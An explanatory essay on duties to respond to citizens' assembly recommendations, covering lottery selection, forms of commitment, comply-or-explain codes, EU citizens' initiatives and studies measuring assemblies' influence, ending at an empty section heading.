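# Duties to respond to the recommendations of citizens' assemblies

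## What is a citizens' assembly, and what is a duty to respond to it?

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, drawn by lottery to mirror the population, who learn about a public issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' juries, panels and councils work in much the same way, usually with fewer people and less time, and all of these bodies, including assemblies, are called mini-publics. Public authorities in 28 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, ran 716 such exercises between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*. German organisers launched or completed 58 mini-publics in 2025, according to the *2025 review* (2026) on the German portal Bürgerrat.

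Most citizens' assemblies have no power to make decisions. The government, parliament, council or company that sets one up (its commissioning authority) receives a report and may do as it likes with it, unless it has agreed to limits beforehand. The usual limit is a modest one, a duty to respond, which requires the authority to answer the recommendations publicly, normally by a deadline. The question is whether such a duty changes what authorities decide or only how they announce decisions they would have made anyway. This applies to parliaments and ministries, and also to AI developers that ask the public how their models should behave.

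### The lottery

Organisers normally select members in two draws. They first send invitations to people picked at random. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, part of a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes the method, gives a range of 2,000 to 30,000 invitations. Only a small share of people accept. The organisers then draw the members from these volunteers, using quotas for age, gender, place and some marker of income or education so that the final group resembles the population. Some also ask about attitudes. Climate Assembly UK, for instance, asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change.

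Without the quotas, the group would resemble the people who answer such letters, and graduates answer more often than others. But quotas can make volunteers' chances of selection unequal. If 200 of 300 volunteers are graduates and a panel of 40 must be half graduates, each graduate has a one-in-ten chance of a seat and everyone else has one in five. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, tested ten real pools of volunteers and found that widely used software made chances far more unequal than the quotas required. In one pool, 1,727 people competed for 110 places. The average chance was 6.4%, but the software gave some volunteers at most 0.03%. The algorithm Flanigan and colleagues propose raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. In that pool, it raised the minimum to 2.6%. Unequal chances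 matter to the duty to respond because much of an assembly's claim to a hearing rests on the idea that almost anyone could have been selected.

### From briefing to vote

National assemblies tend to have 100 to 200 members, and local ones may have 25 to 40. According to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*, the average assembly in an OECD database had 85 people, met for nine days over 17 weeks and cost about £758,000, though not every organiser reported costs. The average citizens' jury had 46 people, met for five days and cost about £84,000.

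The members first learn about the issue by reading a briefing pack and questioning experts and campaigners. In a well-run assembly they can also call their own witnesses. Then they deliberate, mostly in small groups with a neutral facilitator, weighing what each option would cost and whom it would hurt. They draft recommendations, revise them and vote on each. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for inclusion in the final report at 75 to 80% support. In the Dutch national climate assembly of 2025, for example, 175 people spent seven weekends considering how the country could eat, travel and use goods in ways better for the climate, and ten of their draft recommendations failed to pass.

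An organisation at arm's length from the authority should run the assembly, though the separation is rarely complete. DemocracyNext advises showing draft recommendations to the commissioning authority and asking whether they are clear, arguing that this makes the report better and more likely to have an effect. This is sensible, but it also gives officials a chance to talk members out of an awkward proposal before the vote. If members soften a proposal at that stage, there will be no record of the authority refusing the original.

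The body that commissions an assembly cannot always act on its recommendations. Six select committees of the House of Commons sponsored Climate Assembly UK in 2020, but the government sets climate policy, and it had not asked for the advice.

### Why most assemblies only advise

The OECD's guidelines assume that citizens' assemblies are advisory. As set out by Chwalisz in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, they call on authorities to commit publicly to "responding to or acting on" recommendations and to publish progress reports on those they accept. Chwalisz explains that they don't require more because, in a representative democracy, nobody expects the authority to accept every proposal, though it does owe a reply and reasons. Voters can remove a councillor who lowers the speed limit, but not an assembly member who recommended it.

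A few assemblies have had decision-making power, but openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens' assemblies* calls this "a step too far" for most of the bodies that would have to grant it. The public may be more open to the idea. A 2021 Sciences Po survey of France, Germany, Italy and the UK, cited in DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, found that majorities of 55 to 71% thought governments should be obliged to implement assemblies' recommendations.

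### From no commitment to a binding result

A public authority can make several commitments that fall between ignoring an assembly's report and obeying it. To see how they differ, suppose a town council convenes 50 residents to discuss road safety, and 41 of them (82%) vote to cut the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour.

If the council has made no commitment, it can post the report on its website and leave the limit at 50. It need not explain the choice or even acknowledge making one.

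A council that promises to receive the report and debate it has to put the speed limit on an agenda. Councillors who dislike the idea must then say so on the record or stay visibly silent, but the council as a body may still take no position. The Dutch lower house accepted this kind of duty, a *besprekingsplicht* (duty to discuss), for the climate assembly.

Having to give one general reply forces the council to take a position, though the position may be vague. The council could publish four pages welcoming the residents' concern for safer streets and listing the pedestrian crossings it had already planned, without mentioning a limit of 30 kilometres an hour. The Scottish Government's response in November 2021 to the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which had made 60 recommendations on the country's future, was somewhat like this. *Citizens' Assemblies*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament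 by Schmidt and Aitken, describes a response that linked recommendations to current policy, contained little that was new, and repeated several commitments from programmes the government had already published.

An itemised reply with reasons and a deadline prevents that. The council must accept, amend or reject the speed limit as a separate item and give its reasons by a set date. Suppose it refuses because slower buses would miss their connections. Residents can check that reason against the bus company's timings. If these show a delay of forty seconds, the reason looks weak, and the council has to defend it or find a better one. FIDE's *How to link recommendations of citizens assemblies to policy making* (2022), a note from a European non-profit that designs assemblies, treats such a reply and a plenary debate as the minimum, and suggests a 45-day deadline.

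The Dutch cabinet accepted a *motiveringsplicht*, a duty to give a reasoned answer to each of a citizens' assembly's recommendations, and set itself a six-month deadline in the decree that founded the assembly. The members delivered their advice on 1 December 2025, and the cabinet's reply, in *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026), is dated 29 May 2026. The cabinet adopted half the proposals, said it would keep looking for ways to carry out about a quarter, and gave reasons for refusing others. For example, it rejected a levy on recycled material from outside Europe because World Trade Organization rules forbid one.

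If the council only has to reply, it could accept the lower limit and then not act on it. If it also has to report on progress, it must say a year later, for example, that 12 of 60 streets have new signs and that the rest are waiting for next year's budget. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends a first report after three months and another every six months after that. The Dutch government promised a closing meeting with members one year after the handover and yearly public updates for two years.

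Under the next commitment, the council declares before the assembly first meets that it will adopt any recommendation with at least 80% support unless it publishes reasons for refusing by a set date. This is the strict form of "respond or explain", and FIDE offers a version of it as the more substantial option. The residents' proposal has 82% support, so if the council does nothing, the limit falls to 30. Under an ordinary duty to reply, doing nothing would breach the duty but leave the limit at 50. With 39 votes instead of 41, the proposal would have had 78% support and the commitment would not have covered it.

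Finally, the result can be binding, so that the council must pass the new limit whatever its objections, or must put the question to the town in a referendum. A referendum takes the final decision away from politicians, but the assembly's proposal can still fail. British Columbia's 2004 assembly recommended a proportional voting system. In the referendum of May 2005, the proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but it failed because the rules required 60% of the vote.

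FIDE argues that an authority should choose its commitment before it announces the assembly, so that the invitation letters can state it. Choosing early also matters because an authority that waits until it has read the recommendations can pick whichever commitment is least burdensome.

### Responding, giving reasons, adopting, implementing

Reports on assemblies often fail to distinguish between responding to a recommendation, giving reasons, adopting it and implementing it. If an assembly recommends a new speed limit, the council has responded once it writes to thank the residents and say it will consider the limit. It has given reasons when it explains its answer, adopted the recommendation when it votes the new limit through, and implemented it when the signs are up. A council can do any of these without doing the next, and it may well adopt a proposal without explaining why.

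Section 32A of the *Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009*, which set up Scotland's Climate Assembly, shows how little a duty to respond can require. Within six months of receiving the assembly's report, ministers must publish a statement of how they intend to respond to the recommendations. They do not have to give reasons or adopt any of the recommendations. Ministers addressed all 81, but about a third appeared to match existing or planned policy, according to *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a record kept by the UK Energy Research Centre. A government can therefore respond to every recommendation, and largely favourably, while changing rather little.

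The gap between adopting a recommendation and implementing it is harder to see. The steps that the Dutch cabinet said it was taking at once include a trade-in subsidy for second-hand electric cars, which drivers could use, and a study of how to make repairs cheaper, which has yet to produce anything people can use. Figures for what authorities eventually carried out are scarce. Chwalisz found implementation data for only 55 of nearly 300 cases. In 76% of those 55, authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they had implemented none. This is somewhat encouraging, but Chwalisz leaves open whether authorities were cherry-picking cheap proposals and those already on their agenda. If the council had ordered its 30-kilometre signs before the residents met, the signs would count as implementation even though the assembly had no effect on them.

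### Where the duty comes from

The same commitment to respond can bind an authority more or less strongly, depending on where the authority makes it. A political promise is the weakest source, because breaking one damages the authority's reputation but has few other consequences. Ireland's coalition programme, for example, committed the government to respond to each recommendation of its assembly on gender equality, as a minister told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2021). The French president's pledge to pass on climate proposals "without filter" was also a political promise.

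Terms of reference are a firmer source of duty, since the assembly's members agree to take part on the basis of them. Parliamentary rules can also create a duty, sometimes indirectly. The British government did not have to reply to Climate Assembly UK within any fixed time, but governments have two months to answer a select committee. When the business committee published its own report on the assembly's work on 8 July 2021, the deadline given in the House of Commons' *Climate Assembly UK* (2021) therefore began to run for the committee's recommendations. Statute is the strongest source, and East Belgium's parliament has gone further than Scotland's by legally obliging itself to answer each recommendation.

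In 2021 the Scottish Government had to respond to two citizens' assemblies under different kinds of duty, and it met the deadline set by statute but missed the one set in an assembly's remit. Holyrood's *Scottish Government will make citizens' assembly 'action plan' within 90 days* reports that the remit of the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland committed the government to an "action plan" within 90 days of receiving the recommendations. That assembly reported on 13 January, and the government responded on 23 November, more than ten months later. For the climate assembly, the Act set a deadline of six months. Its report reached parliament on 23 June, and ministers responded on 16 December, a week before the deadline. Two cases cannot prove that the statute made the difference, and the earlier assembly also had a much vaguer brief.

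According to Scotland's Climate Assembly, its members met again in February 2022, considered the government's reply and agreed their own statement of response. The Act makes no provision for this step, and section 32A does not oblige ministers to answer the statement.

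## Why might having to give reasons change a decision?

A duty to respond leaves the commissioning authority free to refuse. If the duty changes decisions, it must either make refusal politically harder or lead the authority to learn something it didn't know. An authority that wants to avoid both effects can often do so and still reply on time.

### What a written answer does

In the earlier example, 50 residents proposed that the council cut the speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour. Without a duty to respond, their report goes to a transport officer who has other work, and the proposal lapses because nobody puts it to a meeting. Many proposals to public bodies probably lapse this way. A deadline means that somebody has to draft an answer and somebody senior has to approve it, so the proposal at least reaches people who can accept it. If the council must answer item by item, anything it skips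 will also appear as an empty row in the table.

Having to give reasons can change a council's decision because the officer who drafts the reply has to find out whether the proposal would work. If a citizens' assembly recommends a lower speed limit, for example, she asks the bus company about timetables and prices the signs. The council may have assumed that a lower limit needs speed humps on every street, and she may learn that signs are enough on most of them. She may also find that the change costs more than the residents thought. This research can affect the decision even if nobody outside the town hall reads the reply.

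Published reasons create public pressure only if people read them. Besides the residents who check the bus timings, an opposition councillor can read the council's reasons aloud at the next meeting, and a local journalist can quote them. Printed reasons can also be compared with later decisions. Suppose the council rejects a proposal because it would delay buses by forty seconds, and the following spring approves roadworks that delay them by five minutes. Residents can compare the two documents. Similarly, a council that refused for lack of money will need a new reason if it still refuses once its budget recovers.

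### Ways round the duty

An authority that dislikes this kind of exposure can write a reply that is hard to challenge. The council could call a lower limit "not appropriate at present", which nobody can check. It could answer that the measure is already in place, because its road safety strategy mentions speed. It could accept the proposal and report every year that work is in progress. Or it could redefine the proposal as "calmer streets", paint some bicycle symbols on the road and count the recommendation as adopted.

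A government could also reply late, after press coverage has faded and the budget is settled. The British government promised a point-by-point response to Climate Assembly UK. A year after the assembly reported, the House of Commons business committee rebuked ministers for not having provided one, according to openDemocracy.

That committee happened to be there to complain, but in most cases, openDemocracy points out, the members have gone home by the time a reply arrives, and the bodies that ran the assembly have dispersed. British public inquiries, which ministers set up after disasters and scandals, have the same weakness. A parliamentary committee identified the problem in 2014, and more than ten years later governments had still not carried out many of the recommendations they had accepted, according to 2 Hare Court (2025), a London barristers' chambers. The government has since promised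 Parliament an update on wider reform, without giving a date. Most assemblies meet once, but a standing body, such as East Belgium's permanent citizens' council or Meta's Oversight Board, can keep following up.

### What refusal costs: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows which recommendations a duty to respond can affect. Suppose an assembly makes ten recommendations. Adopting the easiest puts a burden of 1 on the authority, the next a burden of 2, and so on up to 10, counting money, effort and trouble with voters. Staying silent about a recommendation carries a burden of 2.5, from bad press and disappointed members. Refusing it publicly, with reasons that people can check, carries a burden of 4.5. The authority takes the least burdensome option on each recommendation. Without a duty, it adopts the easiest two and stays silent about the rest. If a duty rules out silence,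 it adopts the easiest four and refuses the other six with reasons.

Suppose an authority receives ten recommendations that differ in how burdensome they are to adopt. With no duty to respond, it adopts the two with burdens of 1 and 2 and stays silent about the other eight. If a duty to respond makes silence too burdensome to consider, the least burdensome alternative to adopting a recommendation is a reasoned refusal, with a burden of 4.5. The authority therefore also adopts the recommendations with burdens of 3 and 4, so the duty changes two of the ten decisions. It still refuses the other six, but now has to say why.

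All this assumes that people examine the reasons. If everyone tolerates stock phrases, refusing a recommendation is about as easy for the authority as staying silent was, and it adopts the same two recommendations as before.

The duty could even do harm by making refusal easier. An authority that ignores its assembly looks rude, but one that sends a courteous letter by the deadline can say it kept its promise, and members who complain that nobody listened will sound unreasonable. If such letters become the accepted way to refuse, and the cost of refusing falls to 1.5, it will be lower than the cost of silence was without the duty. The authority will then reject the recommendation that costs 2, which it would have adopted without the duty.

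The decision also depends heavily on the penalty for breaking the duty. If the penalty for missing the deadline is only 3.5, the authority adopts the recommendation costing 3 and lets the one costing 4 lapse.

| Situation | Cheapest way of not adopting | Cost of the recommendations it adopts |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Silence, 2.5 | 1, 2 |
| Duty, and people check the reasons | Reasoned refusal, 4.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
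| Duty, but breaking it is cheap | Missed deadline, 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Duty, but people tolerate stock reasons | Stock refusal, 2.5 | 1, 2 |
| Duty, with an accepted way of saying no | Courteous letter, 1.5 | 1 |

The example also shows that an acceptance rate is a poor measure of the duty's effect. Where the duty works, the authority accepts 40% of the recommendations, but it would have adopted half of those anyway. If the assembly had made only proposals costing 2 or less, the rate would have been 100% and the duty would have changed nothing. The example leaves out what officials learn. If they look into a proposal they had priced at 6 and find that it costs 4, the authority adopts it, which is an effect of the duty that the table doesn't include.

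### Company codes: comply or explain

Companies listed in Britain have had a duty of this form since 1992, when the Cadbury report set out a code of good practice for company boards. They had to say whether they followed the code and give reasons where they did not. More than 50 countries have imitated this "comply or explain" system, according to Board Agenda, a magazine for directors. The Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that maintains the code, credits it in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) with making fully independent audit committees normal in Britain well before EU law required a single independent member.

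Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tested how the system worked under the Combined Code, which followed the Cadbury code. They checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 against eight provisions, such as a notice period of no more than a year for executives. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%, with the largest rises for short notice periods (35% to 80%) and for having a senior independent director (57% to 92%). The Cadbury code had been looser on notice periods and had not mentioned a senior independent director, so companies seem to have reacted to the new demands. But these two provisions also had the most room to rise, and the study had no comparison group of companies free of the code.

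The explanations were much less impressive. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned something checkable about the company's own circumstances, whether or not the reason was good. The engineering group BBA passed by explaining that three directors had joined within the year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior one. Rentokil Initial, which gave its executives long contracts, failed because it said only that these were "in the best interests of the company". Of every ten departures from a typical provision, about two came with no explanation, six with a general one and two with a specific one.

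Companies rarely improved a poor explanation, and instead repeated it every year until they complied. If they had complied because of awkward questions about their reasons, the reasons should have improved first. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues conclude that shareholders pressed for compliance, when they pressed at all, and paid little attention to explanations. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, with poor reasons or none, and shareholders did not object while the business did well. After Morrison took over a rival in 2004 and issued several profit warnings, shareholders forced a change, and the company appointed five non-executive directors between March and September 2005.

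Share prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After adjustment for size and valuation, companies that complied, or departed with specific reasons, returned over 12% a year more than companies that departed with general reasons or none. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues argue that a gap this large could not have lasted if investors had been reading the explanations. But the gap is almost too large to believe, and they did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while.

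So compliance rose even though companies could easily get by with a stock refusal. The most likely reason is that the code gave investors a short public list of what a well-run company does, and they could check companies against it without reading their explanations. An assembly's recommendations don't have the standing of such a list unless the authority grants it beforehand, as a council does when it promises to adopt every recommendation it doesn't give reasons for refusing.

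Pressure to comply can tempt organisations to claim more compliance than they can show. The Financial Reporting Council's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2021) reports that, in a random sample of 100 companies, too many strove to declare strict compliance and relied on boilerplate. HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021), a law firm's note, reports that an unexpectedly high number claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their reports. A government that wants to announce that it has adopted 90% of an assembly's recommendations faces the same temptation.

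### Replies to select committees

House of Commons select committees, which scrutinise government departments, are better placed than a citizens' assembly to follow up their recommendations. A committee still exists when the government replies, and it can call in the minister to defend the reply. If having to give reasons changes decisions anywhere, it should do so when the government responds to a select committee.

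The fullest study is by Benton and Russell (2013), who coded the recommendations of seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and interviewed 56 committee members, staff and civil servants. According to Caygill's *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, the government formally accepted 40% of the recommendations clearly aimed at it and implemented around 44% of those whose outcome Benton and Russell could measure. These percentages cover different sets of recommendations, but if implementation runs about level with acceptance, the official reply is probably a poor guide to what the government will do. Governments sometimes do nothing about proposals they accepted, and sometimes carry out proposals they had rejected, perhaps once doing so no longer looks like giving way.

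Caygill applied a similar method to all 20 inquiries between 2005 and 2017 in which committees of either house reviewed how an existing Act was working. He split the reports into 504 separate recommendations, graded the action each called for on a six-step scale from none to large, and graded the government's answers on a five-step scale from outright rejection to outright acceptance. The stronger the action a recommendation called for, the more likely the government was to reject it. Most of the recommendations called for relatively weak action.

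The invented example follows this pattern, as the government refuses the demanding items whatever its duty to respond. Benton and Russell suggest that committees may adapt by making weaker recommendations, because the government is more likely to accept them and this makes the committees look influential. An assembly that shows its drafts to officials before the vote could unintentionally start doing the same.

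Neither study can show what effect the duty to reply had, because no comparable set of committee reports was exempt from it. For a long time the government had no usable tally of the select committee recommendations it had accepted. When an MP asked for a list in 1983, the minister answered that this "would not be practicable". Departmental committees had produced over 130 reports since 1979, some with as many as 100 recommendations, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

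### The European citizens' initiative

In the European Union, judges can enforce a duty to give reasons. Through a European citizens' initiative, a million citizens from at least seven member states can ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, the signatories have not deliberated and were not chosen by lot, so an initiative has a different claim to be heard. But it triggers much the same duty. Within six months the Commission must publish its legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, if any, and its reasons. If it intends to act, it must also give a timetable. By early 2026 it had registered 127 initiatives, and 14 had collected a million signatures, according to European Interest's *Commission addresses the European Citizens’ Initiative on unsafe abortions in the EU*.

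The leading case on how far courts will examine the reasons is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019). An initiative called One of Us had asked the EU to stop funding activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission refused in 2014, and the organisers went to court, arguing that a successful initiative obliges it to propose a law. The Court ruled against them because an initiative only "invites" the Commission to act, and the Commission has broad discretion over what it proposes. Judges will check whether it gave sufficient reasons and whether it made a manifest (glaring) error. The Commission had argued, relying on a World Health Organization publication, that funding safe health services, including abortion, reduces the number of unsafe abortions, and the Court found no manifest error in that reasoning.

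That standard would rule out an empty reply, or one that flatly contradicts the evidence, but not a reply that the measures requested are already in place. Minority SafePack, an initiative on behalf of national and linguistic minorities, made nine proposals, and the European Parliament called on the Commission to act on them. In January 2021 the Commission declined all nine, largely by pointing to existing measures. It answered a proposal for a recommendation to protect cultural and linguistic diversity by listing a Council of Europe charter, a culture work plan and a strategy for Roma inclusion, among other things.

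Hungary, which supported the organisers, objected that none of the EU instruments on the list had the use of minority languages as its central aim. The lower court had found it enough that the listed measures could together achieve the objective, even if none did so alone, and that the Commission need not answer every point the organisers had made. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, whose own parliament must by law answer its citizens' assemblies, intervened in the case and warned that such a light test would let the Commission decide arbitrarily as long as it could offer some explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2025) kept the test and upheld the Commission's refusal.

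Initiatives have still had some effect. *From Petition to Policy* (Brandt, 2026) followed the ten that had succeeded by September 2025 and found that they got furthest when they fitted what the Commission was already doing. Right2Water asked the EU to keep water services out of a directive on concessions while lawmakers were still negotiating it, and they did so. The Commission refused Stop Glyphosate's request to ban the weedkiller, but responded to its complaint about secrecy with a 2019 law on transparency in food safety assessments. These recommendations seem to have been easy to adopt, or to have become easy because the timing was right. It is hard to know how many would have been adopted without a million signatures.

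More recent replies have tended to postpone a decision. Save Bees and Farmers asked for an 80% cut in synthetic pesticides by 2030. In April 2023 the Commission declined to propose anything new and pointed to a pesticide regulation already under negotiation. Ten months later its president withdrew that regulation, which removed much of the reason for refusing. Stop Finning asked for a ban on trade in detached shark fins and got an impact assessment in July 2023, but no proposal by 2025. Campaigners against animal testing asked for a legislative roadmap, and the Commission promised a non-legislative one instead, which it presented almost three years later, on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Deferral sometimes produces results, but it lets an authority meet its deadline without taking a decision.

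People who receive replies of this kind also disagree about them. In 2026 the Commission answered an initiative on access to abortion by saying that member states could use an existing social fund, but it offered no new money. *My Voice My Choice wins but other ECI still await* (2026), by the campaign group The Good Lobby, calls this modest but "a genuine step forward". Member states may well not have known that they could use the fund this way, so the reply may have given them new information.

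A November 2026 ruling makes it harder for the European Commission to postpone action endlessly. The citizens' initiative End the Cage Age, with about 1.4 million signatures, asked for a ban on cages for various farm animals. In June 2021 the Commission said it would propose one by the end of 2023, but it missed that date. When the organisers asked for a new date, it said it still intended to act but not when. They sued, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, held in *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026) that the Commission must update an expired timetable for as long as it still intends to act, and that it had unlawfully failed to do so. However, the court refused the organisers access to the Commission's file.

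The organisers waited almost three years after the missed deadline for this judgment, and it gives them a right to a new date. The Commission still does not have to ban cages. The ruling also makes promising to act more demanding than refusing, because the Commission must update its timetable only while it still intends to act. If it announced a change of mind, it would presumably have to give reasons, which judges would review as lightly as they did in Puppinck, but it would no longer have to set dates. This may soon matter for ducks and rabbits. The Commission's livestock strategy of July 2026 gives dates for new rules on hens, broiler chickens and pigs but leaves those two out, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026), an article from a Danish farming news site. The Commission now has to set a date for them or say openly that it has dropped the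 plan.

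## How is an assembly's influence measured, and what do comparative studies find?

A citizens' assembly's influence is hard to measure because researchers would have to compare what the authority did with what it would have done if the assembly had never met, which nobody can observe. Most studies instead count how many of the recommendations appear in later policy. It is similarly hard to tell whether a million signatures changed the European Commission's policy, though a court can tell whether the Commission missed a deadline by comparing two dates.

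Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, systematically reviewed the research on mini-publics and found three senses of influence. Some scholars ask whether decisions match the recommendations, some ask whether policymakers considered the recommendations at all, and some look for lasting changes in how an institution works, such as when a parliament tries one citizens' panel and then makes panels a regular practice. A duty to respond most directly affects whether policymakers consider the recommendations, but most of the available figures measure whether decisions match them.

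### Matching recommendations to later policy

To measure uptake by matching, a researcher lists an assembly's recommendations, collects the laws, plans and budgets that followed, and marks each recommendation as present or absent. The method is inexpensive and needs only documents, so it suits comparisons of many assemblies, but the results depend heavily on the judgment of the person doing the marking.

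Suppose the town council, whose residents asked for a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on all residential streets, sets that limit two years later on streets near schools. One coder would count this as uptake, another as partial uptake, and a third, who thinks covering every street was the point of the proposal, as a refusal. If the residents had asked only for "safer streets", almost any transport plan would match. A proposal for a poster campaign also counts as much in the total as one for a new speed limit. A count taken after one year misses slow projects, while one taken after ten includes many things the council would have done anyway. The authority often makes the first count itself, in its official reply.

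In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) showed how much the choice of method matters by scoring one panel several ways. In late 2017, 40 residents of Brussels spent four days in the regional parliament discussing transport and produced 74 ideas. The region was drafting a ten-year mobility plan, Good Move, and published a first version in April 2019. Vrydagh looked for each idea in the plan. To see what the government had wanted before the panel met, Vrydagh also looked for the ideas in the 2014 coalition agreement and the manifesto of the transport minister's party.

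| What counts as influence | Ideas, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The idea appears in the plan in some form | 48 | 65% |
| It appears in full | 32 | 43% |
| It appears in full, and goes beyond what the government already wanted | 12 | 16% |
| It appears in full, and is absent from the government's earlier programme | 7 | 9% |

The same panel and plan can therefore give a success rate of 65% or 9%. The partial matches include a proposal to replace parking spaces with trees, which the plan mentions without any target or means of carrying it out, and a request that the police pay more attention to road safety, which resulted in a small bicycle unit.

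Measured influence also depends on which stage of policymaking is examined. The final plan, adopted in March 2020, contained 41 of the panel's ideas in full, up from 32 in the earlier version. But between the two versions the region had surveyed the public, held an election and gained a new transport minister from a green party, so the increase of nine can't all be attributed to the panel.

### What would have happened anyway

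The last two rows of the table come from the sequential impact matrix, which Vrydagh developed with the political scientist Didier Caluwaerts. It sorts recommendations by how they relate to what decision-makers wanted beforehand. Suppose the town council's strategy had already promised a 30-kilometre limit near schools and a new ring road. If the residents ask for the limit near schools, their influence is "continuous", because the council already planned to introduce it. If they ask for the limit to cover playgrounds too, it is "enriching". Proposing a bus lane that nobody had thought of would be "innovating", persuading the council to reverse its policy on speed would be "shifting", and getting it to drop the ring road would be "inhibiting".

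In Brussels, the government's first plan fully included 20 of the 31 ideas it already favoured, but only 7 of the 30 new ones, and it left out 17 of the new ones. No idea directly contradicted the government's programme. This looks like fairly mild cherry-picking.

Vrydagh then interviewed seven people who had been closely involved. The officials who drafted the plan could not remember learning any new ideas from the panel. They were transport experts whose own ideas do not appear in any manifesto, so some of the seven "new" ideas were probably familiar to them. But they were preparing a plan that took a clear position against cars while the press was hostile, and they said the panel's support gave them the confidence to go ahead. One called it "a godsend". In *Unravelling a Mystery* (2023), a summary of his doctoral thesis, Vrydagh judges it unlikely that they would have dared to propose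 such an ambitious plan if the panel had backed the status quo. The panel may have contributed little to the plan's contents but helped it go ahead, an effect that counting matching ideas cannot show.

The interviews also explained some of the refusals. The residents had proposed a road toll around Brussels with an exemption for locals. The plan kept only a vague version, which counts as partial uptake in a matching exercise. A member of the minister's staff said that exempting locals would break European law, and a policymaker added that locals make many of the short car trips. Vrydagh admits that these reasons may be good or merely convenient. He heard them in 2021, more than three years after the panel, whereas a duty to give itemised reasons would have put them on record at the time.

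Process tracing is a more demanding approach. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making*, a methods paper, explains how to use it to judge whether an authority would have taken each decision without the participation process. Coders consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the assembly had made a difference, and how likely it would be if it had not. Evidence is useful only if it is much likelier in one case than in the other. A government's statement that it has adopted a recommendation is weak evidence, because governments tend to say so either way. An official's admission that the ministry would have lost an argument without the assembly is much stronger. As an invented example, if a coder starts out undecided and thinks such an admission is four times as likely if the assembly mattered, the odds that it did become four to one, or 80%. Real coders don't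 use exact figures, and they mark a case as uncertain if the evidence doesn't clearly favour one side.

In the main study of the dissertation *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026), Pfeffer and several co-authors applied this method to six climate assemblies. They counted a recommendation as influential only if the authority would not otherwise have taken the same decision at that time, so speeding up a decision counted. Berlin's government reported that it had wholly or partly taken up 43 of the 47 recommendations of the city's 2022 climate assembly, but Pfeffer's team concluded that two had changed a decision.

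Process tracing is still sensitive to judgement. Pfeffer's *Measuring and Reporting the Impact of Participation Processes on Collective Decisions* presents an earlier analysis of the Berlin assembly, which found that "less than 25%" of 43 recommendations had influenced decisions, suggesting many more than two. Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, an early summary of the six-assembly study, found influence in only two assemblies and included cases where a recommendation had stopped a government plan. The finished study found influence in three assemblies and no case where a recommendation had stopped a plan. These changes altered how Berlin compares with other cases, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between assemblies.

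### Which proposals survive

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of which proposals authorities carry out, covers other participatory processes rather than citizens' assemblies in the strict sense. It followed proposals from 39 processes that Spanish municipalities ran between 2007 and 2011, including participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money), strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each process and, in 2014, used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to them. They dropped 40 of the 611 proposals because key informants contradicted each other.

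The municipalities had fully implemented 35% of the remaining 571 proposals. They had altered or partly implemented somewhat under a third, and done nothing about a similar share. A municipality might alter a proposal by building a facility in another part of town, or by running a weekday activity only at weekends. Accepting a proposal and then doing nothing counted as failure, so this test is stricter than the one most official replies face.

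The more interesting result is which proposals survived. Font and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of full implementation while holding other features constant:

- A proposal that both the governing politicians and the responsible officials completely supported had a 46% chance, against 17% for one without that support.
- A proposal that fitted existing policy had a 42% chance, against 26% for one that challenged it.
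- Proposals from participatory budgets had a 51% chance, against 30% for those from other processes.

Cheap proposals and those with outside funding also did better. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listen selectively, and that many successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without participation.

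Some of this could be hindsight. The team relied partly on interviews to establish whether officials had supported a proposal, and by 2014 the interviewees knew how it had turned out, so they may have been more likely to remember supporting proposals that worked. The worst-run processes had also left too little evidence to be included in the sample, and most of the proposals were modest, so the overall rate probably makes these processes look more influential than they are. These problems are less likely to explain why cheap and agreeable proposals did best, a pattern also seen in the recommendations of British select committees.

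Participatory budgets come closest to a prior commitment because the municipality has already set the money aside, and residents often help oversee the spending. Their success suggests that binding an authority before it knows the proposals can raise the rate of implementation. But Font and colleagues could not separate the effect of the commitment from the effects of the budget and the residents' oversight. They did not examine whether authorities explained their refusals, and left that question for later research.

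### How far to trust the OECD's figures

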